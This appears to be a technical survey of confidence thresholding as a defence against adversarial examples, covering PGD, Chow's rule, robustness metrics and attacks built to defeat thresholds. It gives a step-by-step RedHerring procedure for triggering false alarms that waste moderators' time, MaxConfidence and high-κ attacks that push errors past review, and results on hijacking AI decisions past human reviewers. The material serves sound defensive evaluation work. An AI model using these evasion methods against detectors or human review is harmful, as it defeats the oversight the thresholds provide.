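# Confidence Thresholding and the Rejection of Adversarial Inputs in Classifiers

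## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the option to refuse an answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when that answer is little better than a guess. With confidence thresholding, the classifier attaches a number to each answer, its confidence, and gives no label when that number falls below a set threshold, so that a person or a slower system can take over. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read print. More recently, security researchers have tried to use it against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. They hope the classifier will have low confidence in its answers to these inputs,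 but the method works badly for networks with ordinary training, which often give adversarial examples high confidence.

### From scores to confidence

A neural network for K classes ends in K numbers, one score per class, known as logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

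Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class k for the input x. The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The classifier answers with the most probable class, and its confidence is that class's probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.87.

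Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) note in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that softmax is the right choice for this loss under Bayesian decision theory, because the output then estimates the probability of each class given the input. Their network with standard training was mildly overconfident on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its mean confidence on the test images was 0.949, and it labelled 91.1% of them correctly. A confidence threshold can still work with overconfidence this mild.

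### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs specifically to make a machine learning system produce erroneous outputs. The attacker's changes must be limited, because an attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. A threat model sets such limits by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues follow the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on its own secrecy, so they assume the attacker knows everything about how it works. For a classifier that can refuse to answer, this includes the confidence threshold.

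The usual limit on capabilities is a distance. The attacker starts from a natural input x and may submit any x′ whose difference from x has size at most ε (epsilon). Four measures of size are common:

- L-infinity: the largest change to any single coordinate, such as one colour value of one pixel.
- L2: the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L1: the sum of the absolute changes.
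- L0: the number of coordinates that change at all, by however much. (Strictly speaking this one is not a norm, though everybody lists it with the others.)

The set of all inputs within ε of x is the epsilon-ball around x. For L-infinity the "ball" is really a box.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, the range that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses for pixel intensities. Researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, and a very common L-infinity budget is then ε = 8/255. This allows a value of 120 to end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range, which is hard to notice. The attacker may shift every value at once, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and if each moves by the full 8/255, the change has an L2 size of about 1.74 and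 an L1 size of about 96. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

The right measure depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues suggest L0 for data with binary features, and they note that the size of the change may not matter in malware detection, where the attacker needs only a program that still does its damage and gets past the filter. They call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" but defend them on the grounds that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

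### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

The ball may contain an input that the classifier mislabels, and the attacker has to find it. The standard tool is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value makes the correct class less probable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement that takes many smaller steps and clips the result to the same ε.

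Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form of the stepwise attack, and it became the standard one after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their method. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, y for the correct label, α for the step size and S for the set of allowed changes. (The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss; the attacker climbs.) The symbol Π is the projection: if a step leaves the ball, the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside. For L-infinity this means clipping each pixel that has strayed too far. In their CIFAR-10 experiments Mądry and colleagues allowed a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale and started from a random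 point in the box. They used seven steps of size 2 during training and twenty in their hardest test. Seven steps move a pixel by 14 at most, and the box is 16 wide, so an unlucky start can leave the best corner out of reach; twenty steps are ample.

PGD may not find the worst point in the ball, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks they reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they concede that an isolated higher peak could exist. The conjecture also concerns the classification loss, and an attacker who must get past a confidence threshold may want to maximize a different function.

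Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. The goal is a set of parameters that makes the loss small even at the worst allowed point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attack handles the inner maximisation, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update is in a descent direction for the outer problem when the functions are smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

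In 2017, the widened CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under the 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8%, so it mislabeled more than half of the test images despite being trained against exactly this attack. Networks that were too small put every image in the same class under PGD training. These results explain the appeal of refusal, since refusing an adversarial image seems easier than labeling it correctly.

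### Chow's rule

The theory of rejection is much older than adversarial attacks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading blurred or worn print as a statistical decision problem. He assigned a weight to each outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, he considered minimizing the error rate at a given rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most current work to this paper and to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

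The modern statement, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, give it, needs only one price. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, with c between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the true probability that x belongs to class k is $\eta_k(x)$. Answering k is then wrong with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$, and this is also its expected cost. The best available answer is the most probable class, at an expected cost of $1-\max_k \eta_k(x)$, and refusing costs c whatever the input. So one should answer only if

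$$\max_k \eta_k(x) \geq 1-c$$

and refuse otherwise. At exact equality the two options cost the same, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues happen to refuse there.

If c = 0.1, ten rejections are as bad as one error and the threshold is 0.9. When a character is a 7 with probability 0.95, the classifier should answer "7", because the expected loss from answering is only 0.05. At a probability of 0.85 the expected loss is 0.15, so the classifier should refuse, although "7" would be right 85 times in 100. If 800 of 1,000 characters have a top probability of 0.98 and the other 200 have 0.70, answering all of them produces on average 16 + 60 = 76 errors, for a total loss of 76. Under Chow's rule, the classifier refuses the 200 less certain characters, which reduces the total loss to 16 + 20 = 36 but withholds on average 140 answers that would have been right.

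### Why the rule needs correct probabilities

This calculation requires the true probabilities $\eta$, but a network supplies only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's proof of optimality assumes exact probabilities. In their example, two classes overlap, and in the overlap the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. The classifier then accepts some inputs that it should reject and rejects others that it should accept, and no single threshold corrects both errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better accuracy at every rejection rate on optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland, but they tuned the thresholds on the test data, which inflates the result.

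Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, cites a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is already the best possible one. For the cross-entropy loss, *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal rejection rule as a threshold on the divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, and this threshold varies from input to input.

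In ordinary use, inputs come from roughly the same source as the training data, overestimates and underestimates mix, and a threshold chosen on held-out data works tolerably despite these errors. This no longer holds when an attacker can look at the estimates and search for an input where they are wrong in his favour. Suppose he makes the digit reader give the class "1" a probability of 0.95 on an image that plainly shows a 7. The rule puts the expected loss from answering at 0.05, but the actual loss is 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that once the top probability is above 1 − c, its exact value does not affect the decision. This makes the designer's task easier, but it also means the attacker does not need to push the confidence to an extreme.

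Early work on adversarial examples already reported confident errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a one-step attack with ε = 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the perturbed digits from MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A stronger type of network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A wrong answer with that average confidence would pass the threshold set by c = 0.1.

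Some methods do not need correct probabilities, but they make other assumptions. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a new input looks compared with earlier examples, to prove an error rate for the accepted answers in two-class problems. The proof holds for any data distribution as long as the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Inputs tuned against the model do not satisfy this condition.

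### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from their data

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refuse an answer: the input lies between classes, such as a scrawl halfway between 4 and 9 (ambiguity rejection), or it is unlike anything in the training data (novelty rejection). A confidence threshold works well for ambiguity rejection. It works for novelty rejection only if confidence falls as inputs become less like the training data, and Hein and colleagues proved that the opposite happens in the most common kind of network.

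Their theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t). Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose almost any input x is scaled up to αx, with α growing without limit. Because the regions are convex and there are only finitely many, the ray traced by αx eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a fixed rate as α grows. One class has the highest rate (ties are negligibly rare, provided that no two classes share the same linear part), so its lead over the others grows linearly with α and its confidence tends to 1. For example, if the three logits are 0.2α, 0.1α and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at α = 10, 0.87 at α = 20 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

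For any threshold below 1, infinitely many inputs that resemble nothing in the training data get a confident answer. Hein and colleagues note that a reject option does not help against them. Neither does temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, because the top logit's lead becomes smaller but still grows without bound. The problem comes from the architecture. They prove that in radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, the bumps shrink towards zero far from the data, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

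The theorem applies to an unbounded space, but pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1. To test whether it matters for real images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled noise back into the range of valid pixel values, networks with standard training still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images on each of four datasets.

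Adversarial examples lie close to genuine images, where the theorem does not apply, but the same experiments tested them too. The table gives the results for two CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard training and one trained with ACET, Hein and colleagues' method for lowering confidence on noise images and in a neighbourhood around each. "Accepted" is the share of inputs with confidence above a threshold that keeps 95% of the clean test images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, so a classifier of animals and vehicles should refuse all of them.

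| Input | Standard: mean confidence | Standard: accepted | ACET: mean confidence | ACET: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% | 0.948 | 95% |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% | 0.263 | 11.8% |
| Noise | 0.825 | 81.8% | 0.100 | 0.0% |
| Noise, perturbed to raise confidence | 1.000 | 100% | 0.112 | 0.8% |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 100% | 0.633 | 59.0% |

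For the standard network, the threshold rejects one clean image in twenty but accepts every adversarial example, because the network gives adversarial examples higher confidence than clean images. The attack was strong, using PGD with 80 steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255.

ACET did better without losing accuracy (its test error was 8.44%, against 8.87% for the standard network), although it had never trained on a perturbed photograph. It is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it, and the median factor by which noise must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3. Its gains against adversarial examples were also uneven. It accepted 27.9% of them on SVHN and 97.5% on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) trains for low confidence on the adversarial examples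 themselves.

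## Setting the threshold and measuring robustness when rejection is allowed

Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which networks do not provide. Researchers who test defences against adversarial examples therefore usually start by deciding what share of correctly classified clean inputs they are willing to reject. They then set the threshold, τ, to the confidence value that rejects no more than that share.

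### Choosing τ from clean images

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) choose a confidence threshold τ that rejects at most 1% of the held-out images the trained network labels correctly. If the network labels 930 of 1,000 held-out images correctly, at most nine of those can be rejected, so τ is the tenth-lowest confidence among the 930. They used the last 1,000 images of each test set to choose τ and attacked the first 1,000.

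Designers set the threshold τ using only clean images that the network classifies correctly, because rejecting a wrong answer is no loss. They leave out adversarial examples because a τ tuned against one attack might not suit others. They choose τ so that every defence rejects the same fraction of these clean images, which makes the results comparable. The resulting τ differs from network to network, and for CCAT on SVHN it was about 0.6.

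Nine images are too few to set a threshold precisely. If the held-out images are a random sample, the true rate at which this τ rejects correctly labelled images could be from about 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% range). The clean rejection rate is worth checking again on the test images.

### Why the area under the curve misleads

Many papers on detecting adversarial examples summarise a detector by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows the share of clean images that pass against the share of adversarial examples that pass as τ varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn clean image has higher confidence than a randomly drawn adversarial example. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

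The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is an average over all thresholds, including those that reject a third or half of the clean images, which nobody would use. In a hypothetical example, detector A gives half of the adversarial examples lower confidence than any clean image and the other half higher confidence than any clean image, so its AUC is 0.5. Detector B gives every adversarial example higher confidence than the lowest tenth of the clean images and lower confidence than the rest, so its AUC is 0.9. If τ is set to reject 1% of clean images, detector A stops half of the attacks and detector B stops none.

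In real tests too, a network with a higher AUC can have a higher robust error at the operating point. CCAT has a setting, ρ, that controls how fast the training target falls towards equal probabilities as the perturbation grows. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.74 for ρ = 1 and 0.64 for ρ = 6, but at the 1% operating point the robust error was 43.0% for ρ = 1 and only 32.8% for ρ = 6. They compute AUC only from adversarial examples that change the label, so a network that few attacks can fool gets a poor score if it is very confident when fooled.

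*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) surveys published detectors. Tramèr chose papers that reported a robust error or specific pairs of error rates, because a single AUC gave no useful bound on how many inputs an attacker could get past the detector.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Error rates from different papers need careful comparison because researchers define "positive" differently. Stutz and colleagues count a clean, correctly labelled image as a positive, so a false positive is an adversarial example that the detector accepts, whereas Tramèr counts an alarm as a positive, so a false positive is a clean input that the detector rejects.

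| Quantity | Stutz and colleagues | Tramèr |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rejection rate | 1 − true positive rate | False positive rate |
| Missed-attack rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |

Depending on the terminology, a "false positive rate of 5%" can mean that one attack in twenty gets through, which is excellent, or that one good image in twenty is rejected, which is poor. The denominators also vary. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, Stutz and colleagues report a robust error of 100.0% but a missed-attack rate of 93.0%. The seven-point gap is close to the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which suggests that they calculated the missed-attack rate over all test images, not just the correctly labelled ones.

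### Two measures of robustness with rejection

Let ŷ(x) be the class that the network predicts for input x, and c(x) its confidence. Let $B_n$ be the set of all versions of test image $x_n$ that the threat model allows, including the unchanged image, and let $y_n$ be the correct class. The confidence-thresholded robust test error of Stutz and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{n : \text{some } x' \in B_n \text{ has } c(x') \ge \tau \text{ and } \hat{y}(x') \ne y_n\}}{\#\{n : \text{some } x' \in B_n \text{ has } c(x') \ge \tau\}}$$

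where # counts the test images that meet the condition. The numerator is the number of test images for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label with confidence of at least τ. The denominator is the number of images for which some allowed perturbation reaches τ at all, with a right or a wrong label. Because $B_n$ contains the unchanged image, the numerator includes ordinary mistakes on clean images. At τ = 0 every input passes, and the formula reduces to the usual robust test error.

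Testers cannot search the whole ball, so in practice they estimate the maximum with the strongest attack they can find. Stutz and colleagues pool the results of all their attacks and keep the adversarial example with the highest confidence for each image. On SVHN, pooling raised the measured error of CCAT from 23.6% for the strongest single run out of 84 to 39.1%, and that of an adversarially trained network from 52.1% to 56.0%. The pooled error can still be too low if all the attacks missed the same adversarial example.

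Tramèr treats the classifier and its rejection rule as one function g, whose output is either a class or the symbol ⊥ for a rejection. His robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x) \ne y \;\lor\; g(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, d measures the distance between two inputs, and ∨ means "or". An image counts as a failure if g mislabels or rejects the clean version, or if g gives a wrong label to some x′ within distance ε. Rejecting a perturbed version is fine. Because rejecting the clean version is a failure, a defence that refuses everything has a risk of 100%. Under the thresholded error the same defence would score 0/0, and one that accepted only a few very easy images could score close to zero. The requirement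 that 99% of the correctly labelled clean images pass is what prevents this.

Older detection papers often report only separate rates, so Tramèr bounds the risk by adding them up:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) \le \text{clean rejection rate} + \text{missed-attack rate} + \text{clean test error}$$

Tramèr applies this to a 2021 CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, tested against L2 perturbations of up to 4. The clean test error was 5%, the detector missed up to 19% of the attacks, and it rejected up to 20% of the clean images. These add up to 44%, so the detector paper's claims imply that at least 56% of images are safe. Tramèr calls the sum "quite pessimistic" because it counts a clean image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. The sum also doesn't show how much of the total comes from rejecting clean images, and a 20% rejection rate is far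 above the 1% operating point.

### One thousand images, four answers

A hypothetical test set shows how far these measures can differ. A classifier with a threshold labels 930 of 1,000 clean images correctly and accepts 921 of those 930, so its clean rejection rate is 9/930, or 1.0%. It labels the other 70 wrongly, accepting 50 and rejecting 20. An attacker then makes the most damaging change he can to each image.

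| Clean result | Images | Worst case under attack | Errors in RErr(τ) | Denominator of RErr(τ) | Failures in Tramèr's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 921 | 200 become accepted errors | 200 | 921 | 200 |
| Right, rejected | 9 | Always rejected | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, accepted | 50 | Stay accepted errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, rejected | 20 | 15 become accepted errors, 5 always rejected | 15 | 15 | 20 |
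| Total | 1,000 | | 265 | 986 | 279 |

The thresholded robust error is 265/986 = 26.9%, and the robust risk with detection is 279/1,000 = 27.9%. The difference comes from the 14 images that the classifier rejects whatever the attacker does. Stutz and colleagues leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator, whereas Tramèr counts them as failures and keeps them in the total. Adding the same positive number to the numerator and denominator of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, so the robust risk can never be lower than the thresholded error. A stricter τ would widen the gap, because the classifier would reject more images regardless of the attack, leaving the user without a prediction for them.

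The missed-attack rate is 200/930 = 21.5%. It is lower than both because it covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. It excludes the 50 clean errors and the 15 misclassified images that the threshold rejected until the attacker raised their confidence. Dividing by all test images would give 20.0%.

A missed-attack rate on its own makes classifiers with poor clean accuracy look better than they are. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Stutz and colleagues, the adversarially trained network had a missed-attack rate of 47.6%, against 59.9% for CCAT, a lead of 12.3 points. Its lead in thresholded error was only 5.7 points (62.7% against 68.4%), because it made many more mistakes on clean images.

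Tramèr's sum is 7.0 + 2.9 + 21.5 = 31.4%, where 7.0% is the clean test error and 2.9% is the share of all clean images that the classifier rejects. The true risk is 3.5 points lower. Two of those points come from the 20 images that are both misclassified and rejected, which the sum counts twice. The other 1.5 arise because the missed-attack rate is 200 images out of 930, not out of 1,000. If the clean rejection rate were computed only from correctly classified images, as in the 1% rule, the sum would be 29.5%, a tighter bound that is still valid. A reader who has only the rates can't tell how much of the sum is double counting.

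### Other thresholds

All four numbers are for a single τ. *Evaluation Methodology for Attacks Against Confidence Thresholding Models* (Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot, 2019) proposes plotting the whole trade-off as a success-failure curve. For each τ, the success rate is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly and accepts, and the failure rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it labels wrongly and accepts. The invented classifier has a success rate of 92.1% and a failure rate of 26.5% (265 of all 1,000 images). Lowering τ to 0 would raise the success rate to at most 93.0% and the failure rate to the ordinary robust error.

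One defence is clearly better than another if its failure rate is lower at every success rate. When their curves of failure rate against success rate cross, the choice depends on how many answers on clean inputs the user can give up. Unlike the AUC, the curve includes inputs that the classifier mislabels without any attack, and it shows results at strict and lax thresholds separately instead of averaging them.

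The effect of changing τ depends on the network and the attack. Stutz and colleagues repeated their tests with clean rejection rates of up to 2% and 5%, and they describe the improvement as slight. For CCAT on SVHN under the L-infinity attack, error fell only from 39.1% at a 1% rejection rate to 36.5% at 5%. But over the same range, the adversarially trained network's error under L0 attacks fell from 73.6% to 38.9%. CCAT's error under the same L0 attacks fell from 3.5% to 1.2%, so its lead shrank from 70 points to 38.

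### Attackers who want a refusal

Rejecting a perturbed input does not count as an error in either of the two standard measures. Suppose an attacker could push the confidence of all 921 good images below τ but could never get a new wrong answer accepted. The robust risk with detection would be 7.9% and the thresholded error 5.1% (50/971), the same as with no attack, although the classifier would no longer give any correct answers. Some training methods do penalize rejecting an input that has barely changed.

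Such an attack is not hard to set up. The attacker can use PGD as before, but minimize the largest class probability instead of maximizing the loss. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies attacks on confidence itself, including perturbations meant to make it too low. CCAT's training makes the attack easier because it teaches the network to give every class the same probability at the edge of the ball.

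Refusals help an attacker when they waste the defender's time or reduce its trust in the system. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website that filters posts with two models. A text classifier labels each post, and a detector checks whether someone has changed the wording to fool the classifier. If the detector raises an alarm, a human moderator reads the post. The attack tries to trigger alarms on posts that the classifier labels correctly, so that moderators waste their time and the company eventually stops trusting the detector or switches it off. The attacker can query both models and see their labels and scores, but not their internals.

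The attack adds words to the text one at a time:

1. Delete each word in turn, and note how far the classifier's probability for its label drops.
2. Go to the word whose deletion caused the largest drop, and put a blank next to it.
3. Ask BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, for suggestions.
4. Insert the first suggestion that makes the detector raise an alarm while the classifier's label stays correct. If none does, insert the one that moves the detector's score furthest and go on to the next word.

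Adding one word is often enough to set off an alarm. Changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" in a film review did so, even though the classifier still gave the right label with a confidence of 0.93.

Rusert tested three detectors. WDR deletes words and checks for suspicious changes in the classifier's logits. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and flags the text if the probability of the predicted class falls by more than 0.05. UAPAD adds a fixed perturbation known to change the classifier's predictions on many inputs, and flags the text if the label changes. The table gives the share of texts flagged before and after the attack, with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, as the classifier.

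| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news items) | 13.9% → 39.1% | 18.1% → 68.5% | 9.6% → 57.3% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 19.6% → 37.9% | 11.0% → 76.7% | 26.6% → 45.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 45.2% → 94.0% | 23.6% → 93.5% | 31.3% → 82.8% |

Over four datasets and several classifiers, the detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 39 points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD. The classifiers' accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points, because the attack never chooses a word that makes a correct label wrong and sometimes chooses one that corrects a wrong label. Detection accuracy fell most on short texts, since one extra word changes a twenty-word review more than a two-hundred-word one. The term "false positive rate" needs checking here too. The 48.8% that Rusert lists for WDR on Rotten Tomatoes is the rise from 45.2% to 94.0%, whereas the share of texts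 flagged is 94.0%.

Even before the attack, the detectors flagged 8% to 51% of unmodified texts, depending on the dataset and the classifier, which weakens the evidence. A company that could send only 1% of its good posts to moderators would have to set these detectors to flag far fewer texts, and the experiments do not cover that case. One could also argue about whether the alarms on attacked texts are false, because the attacker did alter the text. Rusert counts them as false because the classifier was not fooled.

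Three people who could see the classifier's and the detector's outputs judged whether texts had been altered to trick the classifier. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS (an attack that swaps in synonyms), and only 41% of RedHerring texts. The study used only 40 texts of each kind, and the judges agreed only modestly with each other (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

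Retraining the detector on RedHerring texts helped little. On Rotten Tomatoes, WDR's accuracy under a fresh attack rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with one classifier, and by 8 to 9 points with two others. Rusert proposes a confidence check that needs no retraining. When the detector raises an alarm, the check cancels it if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a limit C. Rusert reasons that an attack on the classifier lowers its confidence on the way to changing the label, whereas RedHerring leaves the confidence high. On AG News, with C at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

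The check can only cancel alarms, so any reduction in false alarms comes with more missed attacks. The loss was 7.9 points against PWWS, which picks the synonyms that most reduce the classifier's probability for its original label and does not try to build high confidence in a wrong one. Rusert did not test the check against attacks that try to build such confidence. The check would cancel a correct alarm on any text that the classifier mislabels with confidence above 0.9.

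## Attacks that produce confident wrong answers

Rusert's confidence check works only if an attack leaves the classifier with low confidence in its wrong label, which is true of attacks that stop as soon as the label changes. An attacker who knows about the threshold can continue until the classifier has high confidence in the wrong label, so a test without such attackers makes a threshold look much safer than it is.

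### Stopping at the first label change

A decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so each tied class has a probability of at most 0.5. With ten classes, it is also at least 0.1. An attack that moves an input just over the boundary therefore produces a wrong label with a confidence of about 0.5 or less, and a threshold clearly above 0.5 rejects it.

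Several well-known attacks stop by design just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, because they look for the smallest change that alters the label. The *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, includes two. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear, moves to the nearest boundary and overshoots it slightly. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted labels and approaches the boundary by binary search. Both measure how close an image is to being misclassified, which is useful for a classifier that must always answer, but they make almost any defence that uses a confidence threshold look good.

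The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016 has a setting for confidence. As Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe it, the attacker picks a target class t and minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus a constant c times the loss

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where Z(x′) are the logits. The loss falls as the target class pulls ahead of its closest rival and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. At κ = 0, the default in CleverHans, the search ends at the boundary.

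If the target class's logit exceeds the next highest by κ and there are K > 2 classes, the softmax confidence is at least $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa})$ and less than $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$. With ten classes, κ = 2 gives a confidence between 0.45 and 0.88, which fails a threshold of 0.9. Raising κ to 5 gives a confidence of at least 0.94, which passes.

A higher κ requires a larger change to the image. A threshold therefore protects images that an attack can get misclassified within its perturbation budget, but not with high confidence. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had no such images at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, because its threshold accepted every adversarial example.

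PGD on the cross-entropy loss continues past the decision boundary, but it minimises the probability of the correct class, which is slightly different from maximising the probability of a wrong one. Suppose one point in the ball gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 and each of the nine wrong classes 0.11, while another gives the correct class 0.05 and a single wrong class 0.95. The loss is 4.6 at the first point and 3.0 at the second, so a perfect optimiser would return the first. A threshold of 0.9 rejects that point, so the tester would record the image as safe even though the second point gets a wrong answer accepted.

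How often wrong answers pass a confidence threshold varies a lot between current AI systems. *JevBreak* (2026) measures this at a threshold of 0.85 for seven systems whose decisions an attacker tries to hijack. On four of them, most hijacked answers fell below 0.85 and would go to human review, so the attacker could steer only 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions past the reviewers. The share was about one in five on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5 because that system gave the attacker's answer with a confidence of 0.99. These shares are lower bounds, since a stronger attack could only add to them.

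High confidence before the attack did not always protect a decision. On gpt-6-luna, 84% to 92% of attacks succeeded in every quarter of the decisions, ranked from the closest calls to the clearest. On JEV, success fell from 62% for the closest calls to 21% for the clearest. Attacks that failed to change the decision still pushed confidence below 0.85 in 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions, enough to overwhelm the reviewers.

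### Searching for the most confident error

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot designed an attack called MaxConfidence for classifiers with a confidence threshold. It runs one targeted attack for each wrong class, trying to make the classifier as confident as possible in that class, and keeps the most confident result. On CIFAR-10, this means nine attacks per image.

According to CleverHans, the procedure gives the optimal failure rate for every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is itself optimal. The reason is that when τ is above one half, a class whose probability reaches τ must be the top class, because all the others together have less than one half. An image is therefore vulnerable exactly when

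$$\max_{x' \in B}\; \max_{k \ne y}\; p_k(x') \ge \tau$$

where B is the ball around the image and y the correct class. The left side does not depend on τ. The input that maximises it gets past every threshold above one half that any input in the ball gets past, so the attacker does not need to know τ. A tester can use the same adversarial examples for every threshold in this range on the success-failure curve.

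The argument fails when the threshold τ is below one half. Suppose there are three classes and τ = 0.38. At one point in the ball, a wrong class has confidence 0.45 and the correct class has 0.55, so the classifier accepts the right answer. At a second point, the wrong class has 0.40, the correct class 0.35 and the third class 0.25, so the classifier accepts a wrong answer. MaxConfidence would return the first point, where the wrong class has higher confidence, and miss the error at the second.

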